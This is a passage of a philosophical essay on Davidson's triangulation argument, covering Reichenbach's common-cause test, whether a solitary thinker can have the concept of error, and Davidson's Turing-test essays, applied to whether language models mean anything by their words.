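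If the screen shows rain, each viewer reports rain with probability 0.9, and both do with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it is actually raining, we have to allow for two cases. The screen shows rain 80% of the time and wrongly shows dry weather 20% of the time, so each viewer reports rain with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and both report it with probability

0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.65.

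If the reports were independent given the weather, the second figure would be 0.74 × 0.74, or about 0.55.

| What we know | Each viewer reports rain | Both would, if independent | Both do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| The screen shows rain | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| It is raining | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The two viewers' reports are independent given the state of the screen. They are still correlated given only the weather, because a faulty broadcast misleads both viewers. By Reichenbach's test, the last common cause is therefore the screen, even though the viewers are talking about the weather.

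If charity only means maximising true reports, it makes the problem worse, because it favours interpreting the viewers' words as about the screen. Each viewer's statements are true 90% of the time as reports about the screen, but only 74% of the time as reports about the weather.

The test also depends on the broadcast being unreliable. If the screen matches the weather with probability *s*, and each report matches the screen with probability *r*, then the gap between the last two figures in the bottom row of the table is

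*s*(1 − *s*)(2*r* − 1)².

With *s* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.9, the gap is about 0.10. With a perfect broadcast, *s* is 1 and the gap disappears, so the weather screens off the reports as well as the screen does. Watching on more evenings would never distinguish the two causes, but tampering with the broadcast could.

There may also be no single last common cause. Papineau (1988) points out that joint effects often have several common ancestors, and that their correlation disappears only when we control for all of them. Suppose the room has a window. Each viewer independently goes by the window half the time and by the screen the other half, and reads either one correctly 90% of the time. If the screen shows rain, both viewers report rain with probability 0.70, compared with 0.67 if their reports were independent. The figures are the same if it is actually raining. The reports are independent only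 when we hold both the screen and the weather fixed, so the test no longer favours one over the other.

So far we have compared two variables that someone had already picked out, rain on the screen and rain outside. We have to choose the variables before we can apply the test, so the width problem remains open. The test can still rule out some aspects of a thing. If two people say "cow" in response to black cows as well as brown ones, brownness won't screen off their reports. Ludwig describes Davidson's approach to width in similar terms, as a search for what is present whenever people make a response and absent when they don't.

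Looking for the common cause that screens off two people's reports gives the wrong result when a fake cow can fool them both. Suppose that each person independently says "cow" 90% of the time when they see either a cow or a convincing model, and never at an empty field. Suppose also that one in ten fields without a cow contains a model. In fields without a cow, each person says "cow" 9% of the time, and both say it about 8% of the time, where independence would give less than 1%. So their reports are screened off by whether there is a cow or a convincing model, but not by whether there is a cow. By this test, the two people have the concept "cow or convincing model", and they make no mistake when they call a model a cow.

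This is the same error as with the television. By this test, whatever misleads two speakers in the same way counts as part of what they are talking about. The last common cause explains why their reports agree, but people can agree because they share a mistake. When a child and a teacher look at a table in good light, little between them and the table could mislead both, so the test gives the answer Davidson wanted. It fails when the speakers rely on the same screen, or when the same models fool them.

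The principle is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports proposed counterexamples and an apparent conflict with quantum mechanics, although the principle is an ancestor of an assumption central to modern causal modelling. Føllesdal was describing Davidson's view, not recommending it. He admitted to "unease" at the idea that causality can individuate objects, and James reports that Davidson agreed.

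### What people find similar

Davidson's own answer was that people naturally group cows with cows, and one utterance of "table" with another. This seems to make triangulation unnecessary, because if people naturally find tables similar, a child would respond to tables with or without a teacher.

James answers that the similarity a lone creature finds is only subjective, and that a second creature's responses provide a check on it. He adds that only language completes this process. Before language, triangulation makes objects available as possible subjects of thought but does not yet make any thought determinately about them.

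*Davidson's Triangulation*, a paper on whether the account is circular, argues that we can apply standards of similarity to a learner's reactions before she is aware of them. This seems right, and parents do it all the time. If so, relying on the teacher's standards doesn't beg the question, even though the child doesn't yet grasp them. Montminy's worry is harder to answer. If Robinson's word is about bananas because Friday naturally groups bananas together, we need a reason to think that Friday groups bananas and not his own stimulations. Davidson's claim that we are built to find distal objects similar would give us that reason, but it settles the distance problem before triangulation plays any part.

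The appeal to shared standards does better with width. It explains why a teacher and child who have seen a few dozen tables don't go on to apply the word to an arbitrary mix of things, even though the tables they have seen don't rule that out. Ludwig doubts that every thinker would share these standards. He points out that some animals find their way by smell or hearing, and that different colours stand out to different animals. A thinking creature that evolved where light was of little use might sort its surroundings in ways we wouldn't notice. This is a serious problem for showing what all thought requires, but a much smaller one for explaining how human children learn "table".

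### Leaving the choice to the speakers

Verheggen can accept most of these objections, because on her reading the speakers, rather than the causal pattern, decide which features matter. Fergestad (2026), in *Triangulation and Ethics*, takes a similar position, which he first worked out with the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg. They held that describing a causal pattern without mentioning anyone's thoughts or purposes can't capture how creatures communicate. Davidson says that a child alone could not know what it was responding to, and Fergestad takes him to mean that the child won't attend to a table until tables play some part in its social life.

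Ludwig still wants any difference in meaning to come with some difference in behaviour, which is a weaker demand than reducing meaning to behaviour. Davidson accepted this, since he held that nothing is part of meaning if nobody could work it out from all the relevant evidence. Ludwig also doubts that speakers can settle what they mean by deciding it, because anyone who makes a decision already has thoughts with definite content.

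Ludwig then tries to show that conversation adds nothing. He imagines two people who come into existence by a freak accident on opposite sides of an island, as exact physical duplicates of two friends who speak English. If some bizarre interpretation fits everything that one of them would ever say or do as well as the natural interpretation does, there should be a matching bizarre interpretation of the other. When the two meet and disagree about whether they have picked blackberries from a bush before, the natural interpretations fit together. Ludwig sees no reason why the bizarre ones shouldn't fit together too, in which case the conversation would not rule them out.

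For some interpretations this is plainly correct. Montminy's stimulation reading fits anything Robinson and Friday could say to each other, because he designed it to be true whenever the ordinary reading is. It is less clear for interpretations that disagree about when a speaker is right, as in the case of the two television viewers. Suppose the screen shows rain and both viewers have said that it's raining. Then one looks out at a dry street and says, "No, it isn't raining. The forecast was wrong." If "it's raining" is about the weather, she is correcting herself. If it meant that the screen showed rain, she would be denying something in plain view. An interpreter could save that reading only by attributing an absurd mistake to her, or by giving "forecast" and "wrong" new meanings as well.

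Verheggen is right that what people say to one another can show whether a word is about the screen or the weather when the correlation between their reports points to the wrong one. Reichenbach's test leaves this out. But the example gives less support to her claim that an interpreter has to join the conversation. Someone listening at the door could have drawn the same conclusion by assuming that the speaker was largely consistent and could see the street. The remark about the forecast didn't depend on the second viewer either, because a woman watching television alone could have looked out of the window and taken back what she had just said.

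## Whether one observer could do it alone

Davidson thought that someone who had never talked with anyone couldn't have the idea of being wrong, and that without this idea she couldn't believe anything. He could still agree that a woman who looks out of her window and takes back what she said about the rain has found her own mistake, because she learned to talk from other people and already had the idea of a mistake.

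Ludwig calls the reasoning the argument from error. In outline:

1. Having the concept of belief requires having the concept of error, that is, of things being a certain way whatever anyone believes about them.
2. A creature has the concept of error only if something in its experience and behaviour gives it a use for the concept.
3. Only communication with another creature, in a shared language, gives it such a use.
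4. So a creature has the concept of belief only if it has communicated with another.

Davidson also held that anyone who has beliefs must have the concept of belief. If he was right, a creature that has never communicated has no beliefs.

Communication gives us a use for the idea of error, since an interpreter can sometimes make better sense of a speaker by supposing that he is mistaken. But this doesn't show that only communication could do so, as the argument requires.

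### The man who cannot move

Instead of proving that claim, Davidson offered the image of a man bolted to the earth, who can see in which direction things lie but not how far away they are. Ludwig takes the underlying principle to be that we can think of a thing as lying at some distance only if we have a way to work out the distance. Davidson thought the idea of error was similar, in that the man could suspect his picture of the world was wrong only if he had another picture to compare it with.

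Davidson's analogy leaves open whether the second point of view must be another person's. If the man were not bolted down, he could work out the distance to a tower as the surveyor did, by observing it from one place and then from another. Davidson still has to explain why one person who can move is enough for measuring distance but not for making sense of error.

### Looking again

Ludwig describes someone who thinks he sees a man standing on a hillside. He walks closer, and two minutes later he sees only a small withered tree. "There was a man there" and "There is a tree there now" conflict only because he also believes that two things can't be in one place at once, that trees don't take root in a few minutes and that men don't turn into trees. To be consistent he has to give up one of these beliefs, and the obvious one is that he saw a man.

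Ludwig claims that if the walker has the concept of a false belief, he has a use for it here without having to talk to anyone. He doesn't claim that the walk would teach anyone the concept. A creature could drop the old belief and carry on without ever thinking about beliefs.

Montminy goes further, arguing that a solitary creature is as well placed to acquire the concept as people who triangulate. His Robinson, alone since birth, sees a stick that looks bent in the water and later, from another angle, looks straight. He throws a stone into a pond where every stone has sunk, and it bounces because the pond has frozen. He sees a distant horse that seems to have three legs, and he doesn't need a second look because he can compare what he sees with how he imagines the horse would look from closer up.

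Davidson could reply that Robinson has no beliefs to correct, since he lacks the concept of belief. Davidson argued that anyone with beliefs must be capable of surprise, and that to be surprised is to realise that one's belief was wrong. Montminy objects that this argument uses "surprise" in two senses. If it means being startled and changing one's belief, then perhaps every believer can be surprised, but this doesn't require the concept of belief. If it means recognising one's own error, then it does require the concept, but we have no reason to think that every believer can do it. Montminy's objection seems right. A weaker condition, that a believer must be disposed to adjust its view when the evidence changes, explains why a stone has no beliefs without requiring a dog to think about its own beliefs.

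Ludwig's other counterexample involves two creatures, a person and an animal, that share no language. The American philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat and then barks up the wrong tree. We say that the dog thinks the cat is up there, and Ludwig knows of no better way to explain or predict what it does. If we can judge that a dog is mistaken without sharing a language with it, the idea of error has a use outside conversation.

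Davidson doubted that a dog's behavior could support the many connections between concepts that our word "tree" brings with it. Ludwig answers that this shows only that our descriptions are too fine-grained for dogs. Several descriptions may fit a dog's thought equally well, just as several scales can measure the same temperatures. Davidson also can't reply that thought requires language, because his argument is supposed to prove that.

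This example is weaker than the hillside one because the people who notice the dog's mistake have a language themselves. To refute Davidson fully, Ludwig needs a creature without language that can notice another's mistake, and the dog isn't shown doing that. The philosopher Dorit Bar-On takes an intermediate position. According to Verheggen's summary, she holds that animals and young children have thoughts that are "neither purely reactive nor fully reflective", which they convey to one another through expressive behaviour. On her view, creatures with such thoughts could triangulate on things before any of them had the idea of objective truth.

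### Being able to and having done so

Even if Davidson is right that the idea of error belongs to communication, it doesn't follow that a thinker must have communicated with anybody. Montminy distinguishes a strong community view, on which a creature has thoughts only if it has taken part in triangulation and still can, from a moderate one, which requires only that it be able to take part. He argues that Davidson's reasons support the moderate view at best.

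Montminy's test is to imagine Robinson looking at a banana and saying "banana" before he has met Friday, and then doing exactly the same after they have met. The fruit, the word and Robinson's abilities are the same. On the strong view, only the later remark is about a banana. Montminy can't see why meeting Friday should make that difference, since Davidson never claimed that it works by redirecting Robinson's attention from his own stimulations to the fruit.

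A Davidsonian could object that if Robinson learned from Friday what being wrong is, his abilities are not the same on the two occasions. But then the meeting matters only as a way of learning something, and another creature might have acquired the same ability another way. Ludwig makes the general point that when we check which concepts a person has, we look at what he can do with them, and his history doesn't matter.

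Montminy also compares truth with colour. Perhaps a surface is red only if normal observers would judge it red, but nobody has to have looked at it. In the same way, perhaps we can call Robinson's remarks right or wrong only by comparing them with what we would say, but we don't have to visit him to do that. Montminy allows that thought may also require a history of dealing with one's surroundings, which Robinson would have after a lifetime of living among bananas.

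Ludwig also suggests that, to have a use for a concept, a creature might only have to be in a position where, as far as it can tell, the concept applies. A brain in a vat with experiences just like ours would seem to itself to be arguing with people and correcting them. If this were enough, the argument wouldn't show that anybody else had to exist.

Even if these objections are right that concepts require only abilities, and only apparent uses, Ludwig grants that a thinker would still need to be able to use a language, provided that only communication gives the idea of error its use. Davidson would have to give up only the claim that a thinker must actually have talked to someone. Ludwig therefore considers the third step, which the hillside example is meant to refute, the crucial one.

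### Who settles the question

Verheggen tries to defend that step with a case that Ludwig quotes. A woman who has always been alone regularly finds blackberries on a certain bush. One day there are none. She might conclude that she was wrong about the bush, or that she took a wrong turning and this is a different bush. Verheggen says that nothing obliges her to draw one conclusion rather than the other, and whichever she draws will be correct by her own standards. A solitary person who disagrees with herself would, Verheggen says, "always have the only say". If a companion insists that they took a wrong turning, the answer no longer depends on her alone.

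Verheggen thinks the companion has to be a speaker, because someone who "settled a dispute" with a dog would have to decide for herself what the dog's side was, and so would be no better off than she would be alone.

But Ludwig points out that if the woman decides wrongly and acts on her decision, the consequences will often show it. *Triangulation* (2021), a blog post defending the solitary thinker, gives her a map of the wood with the distances marked in paces. She can also keep a diary, look at the neighbouring bushes and search the ground for pips that birds have left. None of this proves which explanation is right, but it makes some more likely than others, and she may find out later that she chose badly. Scientists are in the same position whenever several theories fit their data, and we still think a scientist working alone can be wrong.

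This answers the case as Verheggen tells it, but she has a deeper worry about what would count as the same bush. On her account, two speakers settle together when a word applies, and afterwards the world determines whether it applies on a given occasion. A solitary woman has to settle alone when a word applies. Her map can show that she is standing where she picked blackberries last week, but it can't stop her from using "the same bush" from now on for any bush with fruit on it, in which case she was never wrong. If she did this in company, someone could object that she used to mean something else.

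Verheggen has found a real difference between a person alone and a pair of speakers, but it is not clear that it shows what she needs. Someone playing patience can cheat without anyone objecting, but cheating still differs from following the rules, and a solitary player can do either. Verheggen could answer that the rules of patience come from other people, and that a woman who had always been alone would have no rule to break or keep. But a pair of speakers must also get their standard from somewhere, and they could bend it together with nobody to object. Verheggen replies that to reach agreement, they must already have distinguished what is the same from what only seems the same.

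The blog post asks how a second person could help. If the woman alone doesn't understand that two remarks can contradict each other, another person's remarks will be more noise to her. If she does understand it, she can contradict herself. Verheggen says that her own argument is a reductio. She assumes that the solitary woman has thoughts, finds that the woman still couldn't acquire the idea of objectivity, and concludes that the woman had no thoughts after all. She also assumes that the pair have thoughts, and finds that the idea makes sense in their case. This is a fair procedure, but it depends on the woman being unable to correct herself, and the map and the diary suggest that she can.

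### One system with several sensors

These arguments apply fairly directly to a machine that compares its own readings. In an invented example, a weather station has a camera and a rain gauge, each of which signals "on" or "off". Each sensor is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the weather, and their errors are independent. They disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time and are both wrong 1% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 99% of the time, compared with 90% for either one alone.

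So the station can detect conflicts that neither sensor would reveal by itself. It can also correct earlier readings. If it finds a leaf blocking the gauge, it can discount the morning's readings. Like the man on the hillside, it needs background assumptions to do this, for example that a gauge doesn't clear and block itself every few minutes. Without any assumptions about how things persist, different readings at different times would not conflict.

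Some mistakes never produce a conflict. If a gardener's hose sprays both the camera and the gauge, both signal "on", and nothing triggers a second check. Two people who mistake the same convincing model for a cow also agree, so they have no conflict to alert them to the mistake.

The station can measure how often its sensors agree, but that doesn't settle whether "on" means rain or dry weather. Two sensors that were each wrong 90% of the time would disagree 18% of the time, just as two that were each wrong 10% of the time would. Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't help, because reversing the interpretation of all of them at once would leave every comparison the same. The station could assume that its sensors are mostly right about rain when they signal "on", but it would then be applying the principle of charity to itself.

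Montminy shows that having several senses doesn't settle the distance problem either. Robinson can recognise a banana by sight, smell, touch and taste, and these routes all meet only at the banana and his response. Even so, his response need not be about the banana, because his word could still stand for any stimulation that gets him to say it, whichever sense it comes through. The same kind of reading fits the weather station.

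A Davidsonian would say that the station lacks another party whose responses it has to answer to. Suppose that in thick fog the camera sees grey and enough water condenses in the gauge to set it off, so both sensors signal "on". Either the station has mistaken fog for rain, or its signal stands for a wider category that includes fog. That question can't arise from the sensors' signals, because they agree, but it does arise when a forecaster says "That's fog".

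It wouldn't be enough for the forecaster to relabel the station's reading. Verheggen, writing about human speakers, says that if someone's words got their meanings entirely from another person, we could not really distinguish that speaker from an automaton. The speaker has to tell correct from incorrect uses herself. By that standard, the station would have to be able to take the forecaster's remark as a disagreement and argue back. A second station that only sent its readings to the first would amount to another sensor.

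Ludwig's remark about consequences suggests a way to defend the solitary observer. If a woman who lives alone and collects rainwater calls a night's fog "rain", she will expect water in her barrel and find it empty. Her disappointment is a reason to say that she was mistaken, rather than that she was using "rain" for a wider category that includes fog. If a station did nothing with its readings, we would have no such reason to call one of them mistaken.

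Anyone who thinks a single observer could do it alone has to reject one of Davidson's premises. They could deny that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. A creature that is good at revising its responses may then have beliefs without any idea of error. Or they could accept that requirement but deny that only communication gives the idea of error a use, as Ludwig does with the hillside example.

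Defenders of Davidson have to deny that one observer's two views of the same thing, at different times or through different senses, can help fix what words mean in the way two people's views can. If they also say that actual conversation is necessary, they must deny that two creatures with the same abilities in the same surroundings have the same thoughts. Davidson was willing to deny this, since he held that an exact physical copy of a person, newly formed and with no past, would have no thoughts.

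## Davidson on what a computer would need to mean anything

Davidson discusses the copy with no past in one of two essays he published in 1990 on whether a computer could think, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation". Both are in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), which his widow, Marcia Cavell, prepared for publication after his death. Page numbers refer to the book.

Davidson saw no reason in principle why something people built could not think. He asked how anyone could tell that it did, and the conditions he set became more demanding over time.

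### Taking the rival out of Turing's test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. As Davidson describes it, an interrogator uses two terminals to question a woman, who tries to help him, and a computer programmed to deceive him. The computer's score is the percentage of trials in which he takes it for the woman. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30% chance of fooling an average interrogator in a five-minute interview. Davidson points out that any object can take the test, and that even a pebble, connected so as to give no reply, might pass for "an especially truculent woman".

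Davidson thought Turing was right to hide the machine's appearance. If his best friend turned out to have hatched from an egg, or to be made of silicon, he would still think his friend had a mind. He also accepted Turing's reliance on outward evidence alone, since we have no other evidence of each other's minds.

The comparison with a person bothered Davidson more, because tricks can fool even a shrewd interrogator for a while. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* ("Language, Thought and Turing"), describes some early examples. In 1979 five psychiatrists each interviewed a human being and PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, and only one identified both correctly. In 1991 a program called PC Therapist convinced five of ten judges that it was human by making flippant remarks, although its conversation was incoherent. The opposite mistake is also possible,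 because something could think and still be easy to tell from a person.

On page 81, Davidson modified the test. The interrogator now questions a single object and decides whether it is thinking. He can't see the object, so he can't reason that it is human and therefore thinks. He has to identify particular thoughts, and he can tell that the object means something by its words only if he can tell what it means.

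### Why good answers are not enough

Suppose the object replies in perfect English, its answers fit the questions, and it seems to know a lot about the world. Davidson grants that this couldn't be an accident and that someone's knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible. But even if the interrogator has been truthfully assured that nobody is typing the replies, he still doesn't know whether the knowledge belongs to the object.

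A programmer who understood English may have supplied rules that connect words only with other words. The words on the screen would then mean something, as the words in a printed timetable do, but the object would mean nothing by them. Davidson says that the interrogator has "no clue to the semantics of the object" (p. 82), meaning the connections between its words and things in the world.

We don't have this trouble with a pen friend, because we know that she is a person and that people learn words among the things the words are about. When we meet a speaker of an unknown language, we can watch what she responds to. Turing's interrogator doesn't know whether the other party is a person and can't watch what it responds to. Davidson complains on page 83 that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed".

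### Bringing the object into the open

Davidson therefore changed the test again. The interrogator now watches the object deal with its surroundings and with him, so that the two of them and the things around them form a triangle. The object's body matters after all, because the object must respond to many of the features of the world that the interrogator notices, and he must be able to see it respond.

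The computer need not have human senses. Davidson observes that blind people can perceive the same things as sighted people, and that there are many ways to express an emotion. But large differences from people in size, movement or what it can perceive would make the computer harder to understand. He admits he doesn't know how much like a person it would have to be. On page 84 he says it makes most sense to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as it is with a growing child. Someone who accepts this can say that a machine has the beginnings of thought without deciding whether it has a mind.

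### Dogs, cogs and the swamp

After long observation, the interrogator may find that the object uses words just as he does. If the object were a person, he could assume she learned to call dogs "dogs" by meeting dogs. But a computer may have sensors and a program that make it produce "That's a dog" whenever someone asks and a dog is in range. Somebody's knowledge of dogs helped to produce this response, but Davidson doubts that this gives the computer any such knowledge.

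Davidson compares the computer with a person who has never seen or heard of a dog. The animals she knows look exactly like dogs but are something else, which he calls "cogs". When she meets a dog and says "That's a dog", she is disposed to speak just as we do, but Davidson says that her word applies to cogs and that she has made a mistake. He borrowed the argument from Putnam, who made the same point about water with his Twin Earth example. Davidson concludes that a computer with no experience or memory of dogs can't mean dog by "dog", and that there is no reason to think it means anything at all (p. 85).

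The example supports only part of this conclusion. If Davidson is right about the cogs, a speaker's past can determine which of two things her word is about. But to conclude that a machine without a past means nothing, we also have to assume that its present use of words can't give them any meaning. Davidson's certainty about cogs also fits badly with his reply to Putnam about water, where he did not see why a hidden difference had to matter. If cogs resemble dogs in every way anyone can observe, the speaker's word might cover both.

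"Representation and Interpretation" describes a copy of Davidson that has no past. Lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produces an object physically identical to him. The copy seems to recognise his friends and answer them in English. When Davidson first told the story, in 1987, the copy also moved into his house and appeared to write articles on radical interpretation. He held that it could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and that it had no thoughts.

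On pages 87 and 88, Davidson lists being born in the usual way and being made of the usual materials among the features a thinker could do without, but he does not list having a history. He holds that a thought about stars, squid or sawdust must trace back causally to samples of them, so the copy's problem is its lack of a history, not its strange origin. The causal requirement seems clearly right for memory, since nobody born after the American Civil War can remember it, however much they have read. It is less obvious for a general word such as "dog".

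### One thought needs many others

Even a machine with the right history would need much more than a few correct responses. Davidson's example is chess (p. 89). To play it, one must want to win, or at least understand what winning is, and this requires some idea of rules, of games and of doing things for their own sake. Likewise, we may learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but Davidson denies that the computer knows this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Someone could add these facts, but each of them depends on others. Davidson says that until a system contains much of the basic information that people have, information may be *represented* in it, but we can't interpret the system as *having* the information.

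We could not learn what the computer thinks from its program either. A program describes how a machine turns some marks into others, and Davidson argues that this description leaves out what the marks refer to and whether they are true. He adds that even someone who had copied a person molecule by molecule might not know what the copy thought.

Davidson's reason is that we presume people's beliefs are consistent when we interpret them. We would doubt any interpretation on which a woman believes both that Tahiti is east of Honolulu and that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, but nothing in physics or in a program corresponds to this standard. He concludes on page 99 that the only way to find out whether a device has beliefs is to try to interpret its behaviour as we interpret a person's.

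### Three machines

These verdicts apply Davidson's conditions to today's language models, which he did not write about.

A person using a text-only chatbot is in much the same position as the interrogator in the modified test. However well the chatbot answers, she can't watch it respond to anything except text. Davidson's story about a programmer doesn't quite fit, since nobody wrote the rules by which a language model connects words. The model learned these connections from the writing of many people who had met dogs. But those people still connected the words to the dogs, so there is still doubt about whose knowledge it is.

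The history requirement counts more strongly against the chatbot, because it has encountered sentences about dogs but never dogs. By the standard of page 85, there is no reason to think that it means anything by "dog". A defender could point out that the sentences trace back to dogs, which *Understanding AI* (2024) calls an indirect causal grounding, and that Davidson says only that a thought must "somehow" trace back to samples. But if any route were enough, the machine with the built-in response would qualify too, since its programmer knew about dogs. Davidson evidently wanted the thinker to have done some of the learning itself, and he says so about artefacts on page 89.

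An interpreter who can see a camera-equipped machine with built-in responses has more reason to think it means something, because it produces "That's a dog" when a dog is in front of it. Davidson would still deny that it means anything, because it has learned nothing from dogs. If this sentence is all it can produce, it also lacks the other beliefs that a belief about dogs requires. A system that learns from labelled photographs is harder to classify, because dogs helped to cause the photographs. The essays do not settle whether learning from photographs counts as experience of dogs.

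Suppose a robot has spent years in a household where people pointed things out to it, corrected it and argued with it. If it also has a wide range of beliefs and wants that its companions can make sense of, nothing in either essay is a reason to deny that it thinks. Turing himself had suggested giving a machine sense organs and letting it learn as a child does. Davidson notes that Turing saw this only as an efficient way to produce a mature mind, whereas Davidson thinks some such history is essential.

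Machines raise a further problem because we can copy them. Suppose the manufacturer loads everything the robot has learned into a second body. The new robot has never met a dog, but unlike Swampman, it has states that come from the original's dealings with dogs. If an artefact must have done its own learning, the new robot means nothing when it is first switched on, although it behaves exactly like the original. If inherited learning counts, Davidson needs to explain why what a machine inherits from its programmer does not count. Most systems people now use are copies in this sense, so the question matters more for machines than for people.

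### Is thinking the same as thinking about dogs?

In *Davidson on Turing*, Kuczynski (2005) accepts that some thoughts require causal ties. He imagines Robo-John, a machine that behaves exactly like a man named John but came together by chance in a sandstorm. When Robo-John produces "Plato was wise", it does not refer to Plato, because nothing connects it with him. Kuczynski holds that this lack of causal ties deprives Robo-John of certain concepts but does not rule out thought altogether. He thinks it may be as intelligent as John.

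Kuczynski's main evidence comes from dreams. Someone who dreams of a unicorn is thinking, although no unicorn has ever caused anything. A brain in a vat could dream too. He adds that the concept of a leg is a concept of what legs do, so one could have it without contact with any leg. He also finds it absurd that contact with the world should make someone a better mathematician than an exact copy of her brain. If Davidson's defenders insist that the copy grasps no propositions, Kuczynski replies that we should stop defining intelligence as skill with propositions, because the copy of a brilliant brain is plainly not stupid.

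The dream argument seems weaker than the one about mathematics. People who dream of unicorns have encountered horses and horns, or at least animals and pointed things, while a brain that has always been in a vat has encountered nothing. Davidson would dispute that such a brain could dream of anything. He could make a similar reply about legs, since knowing what legs do requires ideas of standing, walking and weight. But nobody has causal contact with numbers, and neither essay explains why a machine would need to have encountered dogs to understand arithmetic.

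Davidson's statements vary in strength. On page 88 he says that without causal history a brain could have no ordinary thoughts about ordinary objects, which Kuczynski could almost accept. On the next page he says that an artefact can't have thoughts unless it has learned from the world. Kuczynski's objection weakens this second claim more than it weakens Davidson's criticism of Turing. Kuczynski takes Davidson to conclude that Turing's machine doesn't think, but the argument about the screen shows only that the interrogator can't tell whether it does.

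### An interpreter meets the copy

A more serious difficulty comes from Davidson's own theory of interpretation. Suppose a radical interpreter meets the swamp copy and notes which sentences it holds true and in what circumstances. She finds what she would have found with Davidson, so she reaches the same interpretation. If the copy means nothing, her interpretation is wrong, and she could not have discovered the mistake from any evidence about how it is now disposed to speak.

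Yet Davidson held that whatever an interpreter can't learn from behaviour is no part of meaning. Ludwig and the American philosopher Ernest Lepore saw that this conflicts with Davidson's verdict that the copy means nothing by its words. By the same verdict, Ludwig's two accidental duplicates on the island would only be making noises at each other when they met.

Goldberg (2012), in *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning*, thinks the conflict goes deeper than Lepore and Ludwig realised, because the example sets two incompatible accounts of meaning against each other. Both tie a word's meaning to the responses that a suitable subject could have to it, or did have. One account has the interpreter rely on what a speaker would say, while the other denies that Swampman means anything by its words because of what it has never done.

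Davidson came close to the problem on page 86, where he asked whether minds are inscrutable if no present observation can reveal what they are thinking. He replied that we can learn a great deal about people's past from a little observation, but that we have to watch an artefact for longer, until we have observed some of its history. This helps with the cogs, since an interpreter who found out where the speaker grew up could revise her interpretation. It doesn't help much with the copy, because while she watches, the copy will meet dogs, talk to people and begin to acquire the history it lacked. If after some weeks it means dog by "dog", its behaviour won't have shown the change. Treating thought as a matter of degree would remove the sudden jump, but the copy would still behave no differently as it gradually gained thoughts.

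One could give up the history requirement and keep the rest of Davidson's view. A history of interacting with people and things would then be good evidence of meaning, and in practice the only way for a child to acquire it, but not part of what meaning is. This agrees with Montminy's and Ludwig's view that a creature's abilities matter, however it got them. A new machine could then mean something from its first day if it could respond to things and people in all the ways a speaker can. A text-only chatbot would still fall short, because an interpreter can't observe it respond to the things its words are about.

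### Davidsonian readings of language models

Philosophers have returned to these essays since chatbots became fluent. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds disagreement about whether language models have passed Turing's test and, among those who think they have, about whether passing shows intelligence. For Davidson, passing would not have settled the matter. Akoğlan applies his criticism of the test to language models and concludes that they do not overcome it. She recommends tests that also take account of interaction and context, which is close to Davidson's proposal that the interrogator be able to see the object being tested.

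Astapova-Viazmina (2026), in *Тріангуляція Девідсона та штучний інтелект* ("Davidson's Triangulation and Artificial Intelligence"), relies on the swamp copy. She argues that without a history and causal links to a shared world, an AI system risks remaining a "semantic zombie", and that people who credit such systems with beliefs are often projecting human traits onto them. Her conclusion faces the same difficulty as the argument about the copy. Her point about a shared world is more secure, because it holds even if present abilities are enough for meaning.

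DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, doubts that interpretation is a good test at all. He criticises the view that to have a belief is to behave in a way that others can make sense of by attributing it. On that view, he says, a robot vacuum cleaner would want to clean the flat. He proposes describing language models in terms of information, without psychological words. His objection is stronger against looser views than against Davidson's, which excludes the vacuum cleaner for the same reasons as the chess computer. DeVita also argues that machines and animals are too different inside for the same words to apply to both. Davidson would have answered, as he did about his silicon friend, that a difference in materials does not matter by itself.

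DeVita also discusses the philosopher David Chalmers, who wants researchers to read beliefs and goals from a model's internal states. Chalmers warns that finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active isn't enough, because the system could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and either could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. Davidson's argument about programs suggests that researchers could not settle this from the internal states alone and would have to match them with an interpretation of what the system does.

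Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči* ("Structure, Intentions and Speech Automatisms"), thinks Davidson exaggerated the part that intentions play in human speech, much of which runs on habit, with one familiar phrase bringing on the next. He suggests that if we call language models parrots, we should be ready to apply the word to ourselves. But he also describes a case where habit doesn't help. A Czech and a German share a cell in São Paulo, and neither knows more than a few words of the other's language or of Portuguese. To agree on a plan, they have to combine those few words with gestures and facial expressions. People who talk on autopilot can communicate this way when they need to, because they can see what is around them and notice whether the other person has understood. They can have this ability and still do a good deal of parroting, but Davidson's interrogator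 could not look for it through a screen.

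## What a model trained only on text can learn about the world

Davidson thought that someone who saw only a machine's words on a screen couldn't tell what it meant by them. A language model trained only on text has the reverse problem. It learns from more sentences than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it has no contact with the rain, rabbits and tables those sentences are about.

### The octopus on the cable

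In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text could not learn what words mean. They imagined two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which knows no English and nothing about life on land, taps the cable. It studies the signals until it can predict how each person will reply, then cuts the cable and starts replying itself.

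Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. The octopus in their thought experiment has the expressions but can't test its guesses about anyone's intentions, and they call working out the intentions from the signals alone "hopeless". They also think the octopus would eventually give itself away. If a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, an octopus that had never come across a coconut wouldn't know how to reply.

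Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell the story without this last claim, because language models were already giving plausible answers to such questions. In their version the castaways may never notice the switch. The story then resembles Davidson's case of the object that replies in perfect English, and it suggests the same conclusion, that good answers don't show that words are connected to things. But the octopus overhears only two people, while a language model learns from millions, many of whom write about the same events. The number of speakers affects how much a listener can work out.

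### What a learner can get from assertions

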